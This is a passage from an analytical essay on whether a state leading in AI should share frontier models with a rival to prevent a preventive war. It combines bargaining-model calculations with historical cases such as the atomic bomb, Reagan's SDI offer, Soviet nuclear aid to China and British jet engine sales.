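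That concession is the leverage opponents worry about. It is still less than the 0.3 a year that the rival could get at today's odds, and the leader's chance of winning still rises from 0.6 to about 0.68. Sharing part of its advance would therefore put the leader on a path to losing everything, like the weaker state in some versions of Fearon's model, only if it kept giving away more than its own progress added.

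**The leader foresees this and refuses.** Foresight alone is no reason to refuse, since Fearon's leader foresees everything and still gives way. Refusing makes sense if a single transfer would cause a jump in the rival's power. A government can sell chips in batches of any size, but it has to transfer a set of model weights whole, and can limit what it gives only by choosing an older or smaller model. Officials who think of AGI as a line that a country either has or hasn't crossed might see any transfer near that line as a jump, even if the technology were improving smoothly.

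Sharing would indeed give the rival leverage. But the rival stops wanting to attack because it expects to be strong enough next year to refuse bad terms, so a transfer that gave it no leverage would not reassure it. The leader has to decide whether the rival's leverage is worse for it than the risk of war.

### How likely an attack must be before sharing pays

The illustration can put a number on this. All the pies together are worth 10, and a war costs each side 1.

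- **The leader shares just enough.** The rival has to get 3, because that is what it could get by attacking now. The leader keeps 7.
- **The leader shares nothing and the rival does not attack.** The leader concedes this year's pie and nothing afterwards, so it keeps 9.
- **The leader shares nothing and the rival attacks.** The leader gets 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

If the chance of an attack is q, sharing nothing is worth 9(1−q) + 5q, or 9 − 4q. That equals 7, the value of sharing, when q is one half, so sharing is better for the leader only if an attack is more than 50% likely. If war did the leader 3 units of damage instead of 1, an attack would leave it with 3, sharing nothing would be worth 9 − 6q, and the break-even chance would be one third. In general, the break-even chance is what the leader loses by sharing divided by what it loses if it shares nothing and the rival attacks.

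With the illustration's numbers, the rival would certainly attack a leader that shared nothing. But the leader cannot observe those numbers, and the rival may think the coming shift is small or that war would be ruinous, so q stands for the leader's estimate of whether the rival will attack.

The calculation assumes that the leader knows exactly how much to share, that sharing removes the risk completely, and that the leader sets the terms of peace after the shift. It also assumes that the leader concedes this year's pie whether or not it shares, and leaves out the danger that the leader itself might attack to protect a monopoly. The table relaxes most of these assumptions one at a time.

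| Assumption changed | Leader shares | Shares nothing, no attack | Shares nothing, attacked | Break-even chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 9 | 5 | 50% |
| War costs the leader 3 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| War costs the leader 10 | 7 | 9 | −4 | 15% |
| Leader shares too much and cancels the whole shift | 6.3 | 9 | 5 | 68% |
| A 10% chance of attack remains after sharing | 6.8 | 9 | 5 | 55% |
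| Leader that shares nothing also concedes nothing this year | 7 | 10 | 5 | 60% |
| Rival sets the terms after the shift | 7 | 7.2 | 5 | 9% |

The last row follows Powell's version of the model. Even without sharing, the leader gets only what it could win by fighting next year, which is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, or 7.2 today. Sharing lowers its payoff by only 0.2, so a 9% chance of attack is enough to justify it. The leverage objection is therefore much weaker if the leader expects to make large concessions anyway.

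Under the other assumptions, sharing is hard to justify, because Burdette and Demelash judge a preventive war over AGI unlikely. Patell and Guest think it more realistic that rivals would doubt the danger than be sure of it, and that promises of restraint could then be enough. If so, the leader should weigh what it would lose by sharing against whatever risk of war remains after it has tried measures that give up less.

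A catastrophic war lowers the break-even chance, but it also makes an attack less likely, because the war would probably be about as bad for the rival as for the leader. In the illustration, a rival facing war damage of 10 would not attack at all unless it feared being trampled. This weakens the case for sharing in the row where war damage to the leader is 10, which looks the most favourable to sharing among the rows where the leader sets the terms.

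### Whether a model keeps its value

An AI model ages quickly, unlike land, which stays useful for centuries. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, compare frontier models to rapidly depreciating infrastructure. They estimate that OpenAI made about $2 billion in gross profit during the four months when GPT-5 was its flagship, but had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. Competition shortened GPT-5's time as flagship, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

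Leads have also become shorter. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

These figures are weaker evidence about states than they appear, because American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023 and the lead has passed only among them. A model that has just lost first place may also be nearly as good as the one that replaced it.

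A better test is how long the rival takes to match the model by itself. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the index when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Kimi K2.6, a model with open weights from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.4 the following April. The margins of error are several points wide, so the timing is approximate. Still, if the United States had given China the weights of GPT-5 on release day, they would probably have added little to what Chinese companies had by themselves about eight months later.

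This reply to the objection has a cost, because a gift that loses its value quickly also stops reassuring quickly. Suppose that the transfer keeps the rival's chance of winning at about 0.32 next year and that this benefit then wears off:

- If it wears off over three years, the leader can keep the peace by conceding 89%, 81% and 74% of the pie in those years. Its total loss from sharing is still 2, because the rival still has to receive 3.
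- If it wears off over two years, the rival's chance falls by 0.11 a year, which is more than concessions can make up for at that point. The rival attacks next year instead of this year.

By this reasoning, weights that lose their value in eight months would only postpone the danger, and the leader would have to keep supplying new models. But unlike a state that has given away a mountain pass, a leader that found it had misjudged the rival could at least limit the harm by stopping, since the models already delivered would soon be out of date.

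The things a rival makes with a shared model may stay useful long after the model is outdated, because a weapon design or a new material does not get worse when someone releases a better AI system. Software flaws, however, can be fixed by the software's owners. A rival that received Mythos Preview in July 2026 would have found some of the flaws already fixed. Leverage based on hacking should therefore fade faster than leverage based on new weapons.

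### Whether the rival would catch up anyway

If the rival will soon reach the same capability anyway, sharing only gives it that leverage sooner. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. But a rival that expects to catch up has little reason to attack, so the leader would usually have no need to share.

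Sharing is most attractive when the leader expects the rival to catch up but the rival doesn't expect to. Suppose the leader thinks there is an 80% chance that the rival will draw level next year without help, while the rival's government believes it will fall far behind. If there is no attack, a leader that shares nothing gets 6.3 if the rival draws level and 9 if it doesn't, an average of 6.84. A leader that shares gets 6.3 or 7 in the same two cases, an average of 6.44. Sharing lowers the leader's average by 0.4, and an attack would lower it by 1.84, so sharing is the better choice if the chance of attack is above about 22%.

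A government in this position would first try to convince the rival that the rival was going to catch up. That might not work, because a government planning to dominate would say the same thing.

The seven-month average may also be a poor guide for a decision to share AI, because it comes from a period before AI was greatly speeding up AI research. A government would probably consider handing over its best AI only after that speedup had begun.

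### Dependence on the leader's chips

A rival that has the leader's model may still need the leader's chips to run it and to train a successor. That would give the leader leverage of its own, since it could restrict the supply if the rival pressed too hard.

American controls on rented computing power give some idea of how strong this leverage is. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites an estimate by Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that data centres abroad supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. New American rules on those data centres took effect on 19 November 2026. Tencent had already said that reduced access could delay a future Hunyuan model, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term data-centre target. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would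 serve ByteDance.

The threat is serious, at least for a few years, because Chinese chips still lag behind American ones. But each use of it gives the rival more reason to end its dependence. Analysts told the newspaper that the rules would add urgency to China's push for its own chips and computing systems. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the American H200 chips also suggests that it wants to rely less on American technology.

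On present evidence, a single set of weights would lose its value well before China stopped needing American chips. The leader would therefore still have leverage through chips for as long as the weights gave the rival any. Sharing know-how is a greater worry because the rival could still be using that knowledge after it stopped needing the leader's chips.

### What outlasts a single model

Sevilla and colleagues think the research that went into GPT-5 probably informs later models such as GPT-6. A rival that learned the methods behind GPT-5 could use them to build newer models, even after GPT-5 was out of date.

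The difference can be large. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month gap is about eight points. Suppose the leader closes that gap by handing over its newest model, and that both countries' developers would otherwise improve at the same speed. If the rival's engineers can only run the model, it no longer helps them after seven months, because their own work will have caught up with it. If they learn enough from it to start their next project from the leader's position, they stay level permanently. Sharing only the weights probably falls between these two cases, and sharing training methods is closer to the second.

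A capable model can also help to build its successor, so as AI gets better at AI research, it becomes harder to share weights without sharing know-how. A rival could use the donated model to improve its own training methods. The leader would do the same with a newer model and more chips, so the gap between them might widen even as the rival became far more capable. The rival could still fear the leader while having much greater leverage over its own neighbours.

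Concessions may also change the politics of the rival state. In Fearon's model, each state is a single decision-maker whose wishes never change, but in a real government some people favour pressure and others favour compromise. If the leader hands over its best system because it fears an attack, those who favour pressure can claim that threats work. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that sharing leads to war next year because the rival makes a further demand and the leader refuses it. That war would be worth about 5.8 to the leader next year, or 5.2 in today's terms, so the leader's average result from sharing falls from 7 to 6.64. The break-even chance of an attack rises from 50% to 59%.

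A state may learn too late that its concessions won't satisfy a rival. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. Britain decided to fight when it became confident that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him, but by then Germany had gained Austria and much of Czechoslovakia.

A leader could try to test the rival's intentions at lower risk by starting with small transfers and watching what the rival does next. But a rival with large ambitions would also accept a small transfer and wait for a bigger one. Sharing might instead help those in the rival's government who had argued against an attack. Whether they gained more than those who favored one would probably depend on whether the leader appeared to be giving in to a threat, so an offer made before any crisis should be less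 likely to strengthen the supporters of an attack than the same offer made during one.

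## What happened when states offered, leaked or sold a powerful technology to a rival

There is no clear case of a state giving a rival its most important weapon to stop that rival from attacking. The closest evidence is four episodes that each resemble part of the idea. In 1945 American officials debated whether to bring the Soviet Union into a partnership on atomic energy, while spies were already passing it the design of the bomb. In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defences with Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet Union helped China work towards a bomb in the 1950s, then stopped. In 1946 Britain agreed to sell the Soviet Union some of the best jet engines in the world.

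### The atomic bomb, 1945–49

In April 1945, before the United States had an atomic bomb, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told Harry Truman that no other country could catch up for some years, but that the United States could not stay ahead indefinitely because scientists in many countries knew parts of the process (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*). In a July paper, he still wanted to use the head start as leverage, by going slowly on sharing until the Soviet government had put into effect a constitution that protected personal liberty.

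By September, Stimson had turned against demanding internal change in the Soviet Union. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he argued that Moscow would resent such a demand and become less likely to cooperate. He wanted the United States to consult Britain and then approach the Soviet Union directly. The Americans would stop making and improving bombs if the British and Soviets did the same. They would also lock away the bombs they had, and no one would use one unless all three governments agreed. The three might share commercial and humanitarian uses of atomic energy, but Stimson did not propose to hand over a bomb or its design.

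Stimson admitted that this approach might help the Soviet Union get the bomb a little sooner. He cared less about whether that took four years or twenty than about whether the Soviet Union would be a willing partner by then. If the Americans went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", he thought, Soviet suspicion would grow and drive a secret arms race. He feared an embittered Soviet Union that had caught up, rather than one that would attack before it fell further behind.

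Truman's cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September. According to notes in the Truman Library, Truman said that a lasting peace required mutual trust, while the agriculture secretary, Clinton Anderson, wanted to keep the secret. One speaker stressed that they were discussing scientific knowledge, not industrial methods. Patterson fully supported Stimson in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. A record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian shows that the secretary of state, James Byrnes, had begged Stimson not to recommend international talks.

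Vannevar Bush, who had organised American wartime science, had argued in his 1944 *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive) that complete scientific exchange among all countries would make a secret race less likely. As a compromise, he now suggested negotiating through the United Nations, the route Stimson had warned against. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Truman and Byrnes liked the plan, and Byrnes particularly liked that it put off dealing directly with the Soviets.

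On 8 October Truman said the United States would not share its methods of making bombs. A digest by the Soviet news agency TASS, held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, highlighted a Washington newspaper's prediction that the Russians would now work on a bomb with redoubled energy. But Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort in August, two weeks after Hiroshima, so even an immediate offer from Stimson would have come too late to prevent the race from starting.

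The United States eventually took its proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. It was called the Baruch Plan after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it. Under the plan, an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones before setting up any system of control. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

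Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and end its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have known how to make more even after destroying them. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what was happening in Soviet laboratories. This is the commitment problem again, although each government also had other reasons to prefer no agreement. Stalin, for example, wanted his own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country.

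Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was getting the technology from spies. One was Theodore Hall, who was 19 and working at the Los Alamos laboratory when he contacted a Soviet agent in 1944. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944*, Hall said he had worried about an American monopoly on atomic weapons if a depression followed the war, and had meant only to tell the Soviets that the project existed. He did not admit to any particular act of spying, but according to a book on his case, he passed on a description of implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives.

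Hall gave this explanation more than fifty years later. Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* quotes him as supposedly telling his Soviet contact in 1944 that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a terrible weapon. That sounds more like trust in the Soviet Union than a wish for balance, though he may have felt both.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two. They credit most of that to Klaus Fuchs, another Los Alamos physicist, who passed on more than Hall did.

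### Did the leaked bomb prevent a war?

ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) presents the strongest claim in favor of Hall's leak. It describes a book by Lindorff, who believes the United States would have destroyed the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the bomb. If he is right, the leak prevented the leading state from starting a war to keep its monopoly.

Some Americans wanted such a war. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. But the government never adopted this policy in the four years when it alone had the bomb, even during the Berlin blockade of 1948. It had few bombs for most of that time, and they could not have stopped the Soviet army from occupying western Europe.

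Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. Days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. By then the planning paper NSC-68 had considered and rejected preventive war, partly because bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators" in a broadcast that September.

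The monopoly was less dangerous than Hall feared, and its end may have been somewhat more dangerous. Fearon's logic would predict this, because a leader has the most reason to attack while its advantage is slipping away. But the Korean War, which began in June 1950, would have made many Americans more willing to consider attacking the Soviet Union regardless of who had the bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war while both had the weapon, and supporters of sharing could say that parity eventually calmed them. But Hall and Fuchs gave the Soviet Union its first bomb slightly early, while the stability of the later Cold War depended on missiles and submarines that could survive an attack, which the Soviet Union built over the next two decades.

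The leak also had drawbacks for the United States, because discovering it made the government race harder. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that Truman ordered continued work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb four days after Fuchs signed his confession in January 1950. Six weeks later Truman ordered an all-out programme, and the revelations about Fuchs definitely influenced that second order. This is roughly what one would expect of a government that suddenly learns its lead is smaller than it thought.

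There is also some evidence that the bomb made Stalin bolder. In a Soviet account of his talks with the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung in April 1950, he lists the bomb among the reasons the United States would probably not intervene if the North invaded the South. The communist victory in China also encouraged him, so the bomb was probably a contributing cause at most. Still, opponents of sharing worry about this kind of leverage, where having the bomb seems to make a smaller war safer to start.

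From 1945 to 1949 Stalin faced a hostile government with nuclear weapons that no other country had, which is the kind of threat a state trailing in AI is supposed to fear. He kept a large army in Europe and built his own bomb, but he did not attack the American programme or go to war to stop it. His country was exhausted and he expected to catch up in a few years, so he had good reasons for restraint. This fits the view that a rival confident of catching up has little motive for a preventive attack, but it is weaker evidence about a rival that has lost hope of catching up.

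### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan reminded Gorbachev of the Baruch Plan. He said the United States had offered to give up its nuclear weapons when it was the only country that had them and "could have dictated to the whole world", but Gorbachev moved on to his next question.

Reagan hoped that his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. According to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev suspected that an effective system would give the United States a first-strike advantage. American officials discussed several ways of sharing the system. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes a proposal that each side would share its system after the other watched the tests succeed. In *Memorandum for the Record*, Weinberger (1986) wrote that the United States would make the defence available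 to the Soviets and the rest of the world once it knew the system worked. By then the two sides would have eliminated their own missiles, so the defence would guard against third countries.

The American minutes of 11 October, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, show that Reagan was willing to sign a treaty at once committing the United States to share "the benefits of strategic defense" as both sides abolished their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea of sharing seriously. The Americans would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, he said, and handing over high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought its benefits would not go to others. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

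Gorbachev saw no reason to think the United States would share its best weapons technology when it would not even sell a dairy plant, which carried far less risk. His remark about the project's contents also raised doubt about whether Reagan, even if he meant what he said, could make his government carry it out. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, so keeping the promise would almost certainly have been up to a later president.

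The next day, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan again said the Soviets could have the system if they wanted it. Gorbachev instead wanted both sides to confine research and testing of space-based defences to laboratories for ten years while they got rid of their strategic weapons. Otherwise, he said, the Americans might develop a system that let them destroy the Soviet nuclear force. Reagan would not accept the word "laboratories" because he had promised Americans that he would not give up SDI, and the summit ended without an agreement.

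Neither leader lost much by the failure. In December 1987 they signed a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range missiles, though The Harvard Crimson (1987) reported that they still disagreed about SDI. The Soviets later stopped insisting on limits to SDI, and in 1991 the two countries agreed to reduce their strategic weapons. The system the leaders had argued over never came close to existing in the form either of them imagined. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination Star wars the strategic defense initiative*, most of SDI's more exotic weapons were moving further from a usable design by the end of 1986, and confining the program to the laboratory for ten years would have done no real damage to useful research.

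Reagan's offer to share SDI gives the most direct evidence that a promise to share later is hard to believe, because Gorbachev explained why he rejected it. Reagan seems to have been sincere, so the offer failed without any deception. But Gorbachev was bargaining, and he had reason to reject an offer that let the United States continue SDI whether or not he believed the promise. He also claimed that SDI was not a military concern for the Soviet Union at the time, because it could find a different and cheaper response, so he may not have been frightened enough to value the offer.

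In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, complained that the Americans had offered to delay deployment for ten years and share the technology, and "were scorned". A leader whose offer is met with disbelief may decide that generosity is pointless and be less likely to make another.

### Soviet nuclear aid to China

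The Soviet Union began to deliver on its promise to China. The two countries were allies at the time, and fear of a Chinese attack played no part in the decision. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* says that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was at first reluctant to share nuclear technology because this could erode Soviet military superiority among the communist states.

Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, use Chinese and Russian archives to argue that Nikita Khrushchev changed his mind about nuclear aid to China for domestic reasons. In 1954 he agreed to help with peaceful atomic energy when he was competing for power after Stalin's death and wanted Mao Zedong's support. In June 1957 he defeated an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and Mao backed him again. That October the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a complete atomic industry and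 to supply uranium enrichment equipment, sample missiles, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints.

The Soviet Union gave China a research reactor, two trainloads of missiles and hundreds of specialists, and the staff of China's main nuclear institute grew from about 60 physicists to 6,000 people in two and a half years. But the Soviets held back their best technology. The lecturers they sent could discuss only the 1951 bomb design, each covering his own part of it. The missiles were an improved version of the German V-2, which the Soviet army had already retired. Nie Rongzhen, who ran the Chinese programme, concluded that the Soviets meant to stay well ahead. Modern proposals to share AI models one to three generations old are also meant to keep the sharing state ahead.

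The agreement did not give Khrushchev much influence over Chinese policy. In August 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting him, and he then had to threaten the United States with nuclear retaliation on China's behalf. When an American Sidewinder missile landed in China without exploding, the Chinese delayed handing it over to the Soviets for months, and it arrived without the key part of its guidance system. The Soviet Union also asked China to support a ban on nuclear testing and got no reply.

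Khrushchev began to stall. Soviet officials asked China to build a secure storeroom for the model bomb, then said the storeroom was not secure enough. By one account, the model and its documents sat in sealed railway cars for about half a year while the Chinese and the Soviet specialists asked for them. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership refused to send them (*Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, 1959, Wilson Center Digital Archive). The leadership wrote that news of the transfer might wreck talks with the West on banning nuclear tests. It added that China would need at least two more years to produce the material for a bomb, and that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect China in the meantime.

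This did not reassure the Chinese government, which named its bomb project "596" after the month of the refusal, June 1959, and planned to finish a bomb within eight years. The Soviet Union withdrew all its nuclear specialists by August 1960, and many took their blueprints with them. Of the 30 industrial projects it had promised to help with, nine were complete, and nine others had to close for lack of equipment and materials. China nevertheless tested a bomb of about 25 kilotons on 16 October 1964, according to Atomic Archive's *Chinese Becomes A Nuclear Nation*, and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

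Historians disagree about how much Soviet aid mattered. Shen and Xia think China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* concludes that China did not depend on Soviet help, because it was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets had left. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because by the time the Soviets left, the Chinese had trained staff, research facilities and a partly equipped uranium plant, and could finish the work themselves. Cutting off aid in 1957 might have had a much larger effect.

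Aleksei Brezhnev, a Soviet diplomat in Beijing, later called the Soviet refusal to help China become a nuclear power a blunder. He thought it came too late to stop the Chinese bomb and left the Soviet Union with no leverage. *Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* (2009) ranks the refusal among the most important causes of the split between the two countries.

In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. That August, an official at the Soviet embassy in Washington asked an American diplomat how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear sites. Soviet officials dropped similar hints elsewhere. American officials made clear that they would not welcome an attack. In September the Soviet premier met Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, at Beijing airport, and border talks began in October.

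In about a decade, the Soviet Union went from helping to build China's nuclear industry to discussing its destruction. Of the four cases, this one most clearly supports the objection that a giver cannot get its leverage back. It also shows that an ally's or rival's intentions can change while its capability remains. The Soviet Union did not attack, however. China's small arsenal gave it a reason to attack but may also have deterred it, as may American disapproval and the prospect of a long land war against an enormous population.

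The Soviet attempt to keep the option of ending its aid probably added to China's resentment. China received enough help to build a bomb, but the Soviet Union then refused to give more, which China took as a betrayal. A steady supply or no military aid at all would probably have caused less resentment, although a steady supply would have given China its bomb sooner.

### British jet engines

In 1946 Clement Attlee's Labour government let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviet Union a few dozen of its Nene and Derwent jet engines, and Britain delivered them. It wanted export earnings and better relations with Moscow. Stafford Cripps, the minister in charge of trade, supported the sale, and Rolls-Royce was already developing a newer type of engine. The Soviet aircraft designer Alexander Yakovlev told a story that Stalin had asked what fool would sell his secrets.

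Soviet engineers, who had been relying on copies of wartime German engines, copied the Nene and then improved it. The first prototype of the MiG-15 fighter flew with a Nene at the end of 1947. In November 1950 MiG-15s with Soviet versions of the engine began to fight American aircraft over Korea, and Soviet pilots secretly flew many of them. The MiGs were faster than every Western fighter there until the American F-86 Sabre arrived in December. After MiGs shot down several B-29 bombers in October 1951, the US Air Force stopped sending B-29s on daylight raids. Australian pilots flying British-built Meteors, powered by a later version of the Derwent, also lost badly to the MiGs and had to switch mainly to other missions.

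The engine sale supports the objection that a state cannot control what a rival does with its technology. The buyer learned to make its own engines from the ones it bought, and within about four years the seller's allies and some of its own forces faced the results in battle.

Britain's sale of Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union was only partly responsible for the MiG-15. The aircraft's swept wings came partly from captured German research, and Soviet designers were working on their own jet engines. Without the Nene, a comparable fighter might still have appeared a year or more later. The sale did not cause the Korean War either, because North Korea invaded with propeller aircraft. The United States also built the Nene under licence, and a US Navy Panther powered by one shot down a MiG-15 in November 1950.

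The sale also did little for peace. Stalin blockaded Berlin less than two years after the British government approved it. But nobody in London had meant the engines to calm a Soviet fear of attack, and a few dozen were unlikely to do so. The case shows how a transfer can harm the giver when it has no effective conditions attached. It doesn't show whether that harm would be worth accepting to prevent a war, because no war was in prospect at the time.

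### How much the four cases can prove

No leading state in these cases shared a decisive weapon with a rival that it thought might otherwise attack. Truman never made the offer Stimson proposed, and Gorbachev rejected Reagan's. Khrushchev was helping an ally, and Attlee was selling engines. Hall did want to prevent an American monopoly, but nobody knows how the Americans would have behaved without his help. The cases can show how sharing goes wrong, but not whether it would prevent a preventive war.

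These cases are also a small and biased sample. People remember the Nene sale because MiGs later shot down American aircraft, and they remember Soviet aid to China because the alliance collapsed. A transfer that reassured a rival without incident would have led to fewer memoirs and less anger among legislators. Four other cases might look more favourable, so the failures here don't show how often such transfers fail.

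The effects of a transfer are hard to separate from other causes as well. The Soviet Union and China also quarrelled over ideology, Taiwan and Mao's remarks about surviving a nuclear war. The United States might have built the hydrogen bomb without the Fuchs case, since Truman had already received advice to do so. One can say with some confidence that a transfer sped up a weapon, but it is much harder to say how it changed the likelihood of war.

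The missing comparison matters most for the claim that parity calms fear. The United States and the Soviet Union fought no major war against each other before or after the American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, so we can't tell from their record whether its end made them safer. American talk of preventive war grew louder in 1950, and a long peace followed, but neither fact settles the question.

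### Where AI differs

The historical transfers took years to have military effects. The Soviet Union tested its bomb about four years after Fuchs and Hall passed on the design, MiG-15s reached Korea about four years after the engine sale, and China's test came seven years after the 1957 agreement. A government that changed its mind had time to stop helping, as Khrushchev did. But a rival with enough chips could run a copied AI model within days. It might still need months or years to turn the model's work into weapons, but the giver would have no further help to withhold during that time.

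Building a bomb took a great industrial effort, as Stimson noted in April 1945, so knowing the design was not enough. China already had trained scientists and Soviet lectures, but it still needed uranium mines, an enrichment plant and five more years after the Soviet refusal. A leading state that shared a model's weights but limited access to chips would be acting much like the Soviet Union, which shared lectures but limited equipment. However, Khrushchev could leave a model bomb in a railway car for months while he decided whether to send it, but a state could not take back weights it had already shared.

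Secrecy may be a greater problem with AI than with nuclear weapons. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. It was wrong by four years, probably in part because it did not know how much Soviet spies had taken. An American aircraft detected radioactive debris within days of the Soviet test, and the two governments again had similar beliefs about the balance of power. A developer can train a powerful AI model without producing such clear evidence, so after a theft the leader and the rival might disagree for much longer about who was ahead.

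The 1951 bomb design was out of date by 1964, yet even a simple bomb gave China a deterrent, because one warhead can devastate a city no matter how many the other side has. AI models lose their value much faster, so a single transfer of AI would probably give the rival less security, and harm the leader less, than the Chinese example suggests.

Gorbachev's doubt applies most directly to AI. He asked why a government that refused to sell small things would give away large ones, and Chinese officials could ask today why the United States would share frontier AI when it restricts sales of advanced chips. In 1986 the two sides were discussing a ten-year delay before either could deploy a missile defence, whereas a rival that feared a sudden advance in AI might have only months to decide whether to believe an offer.
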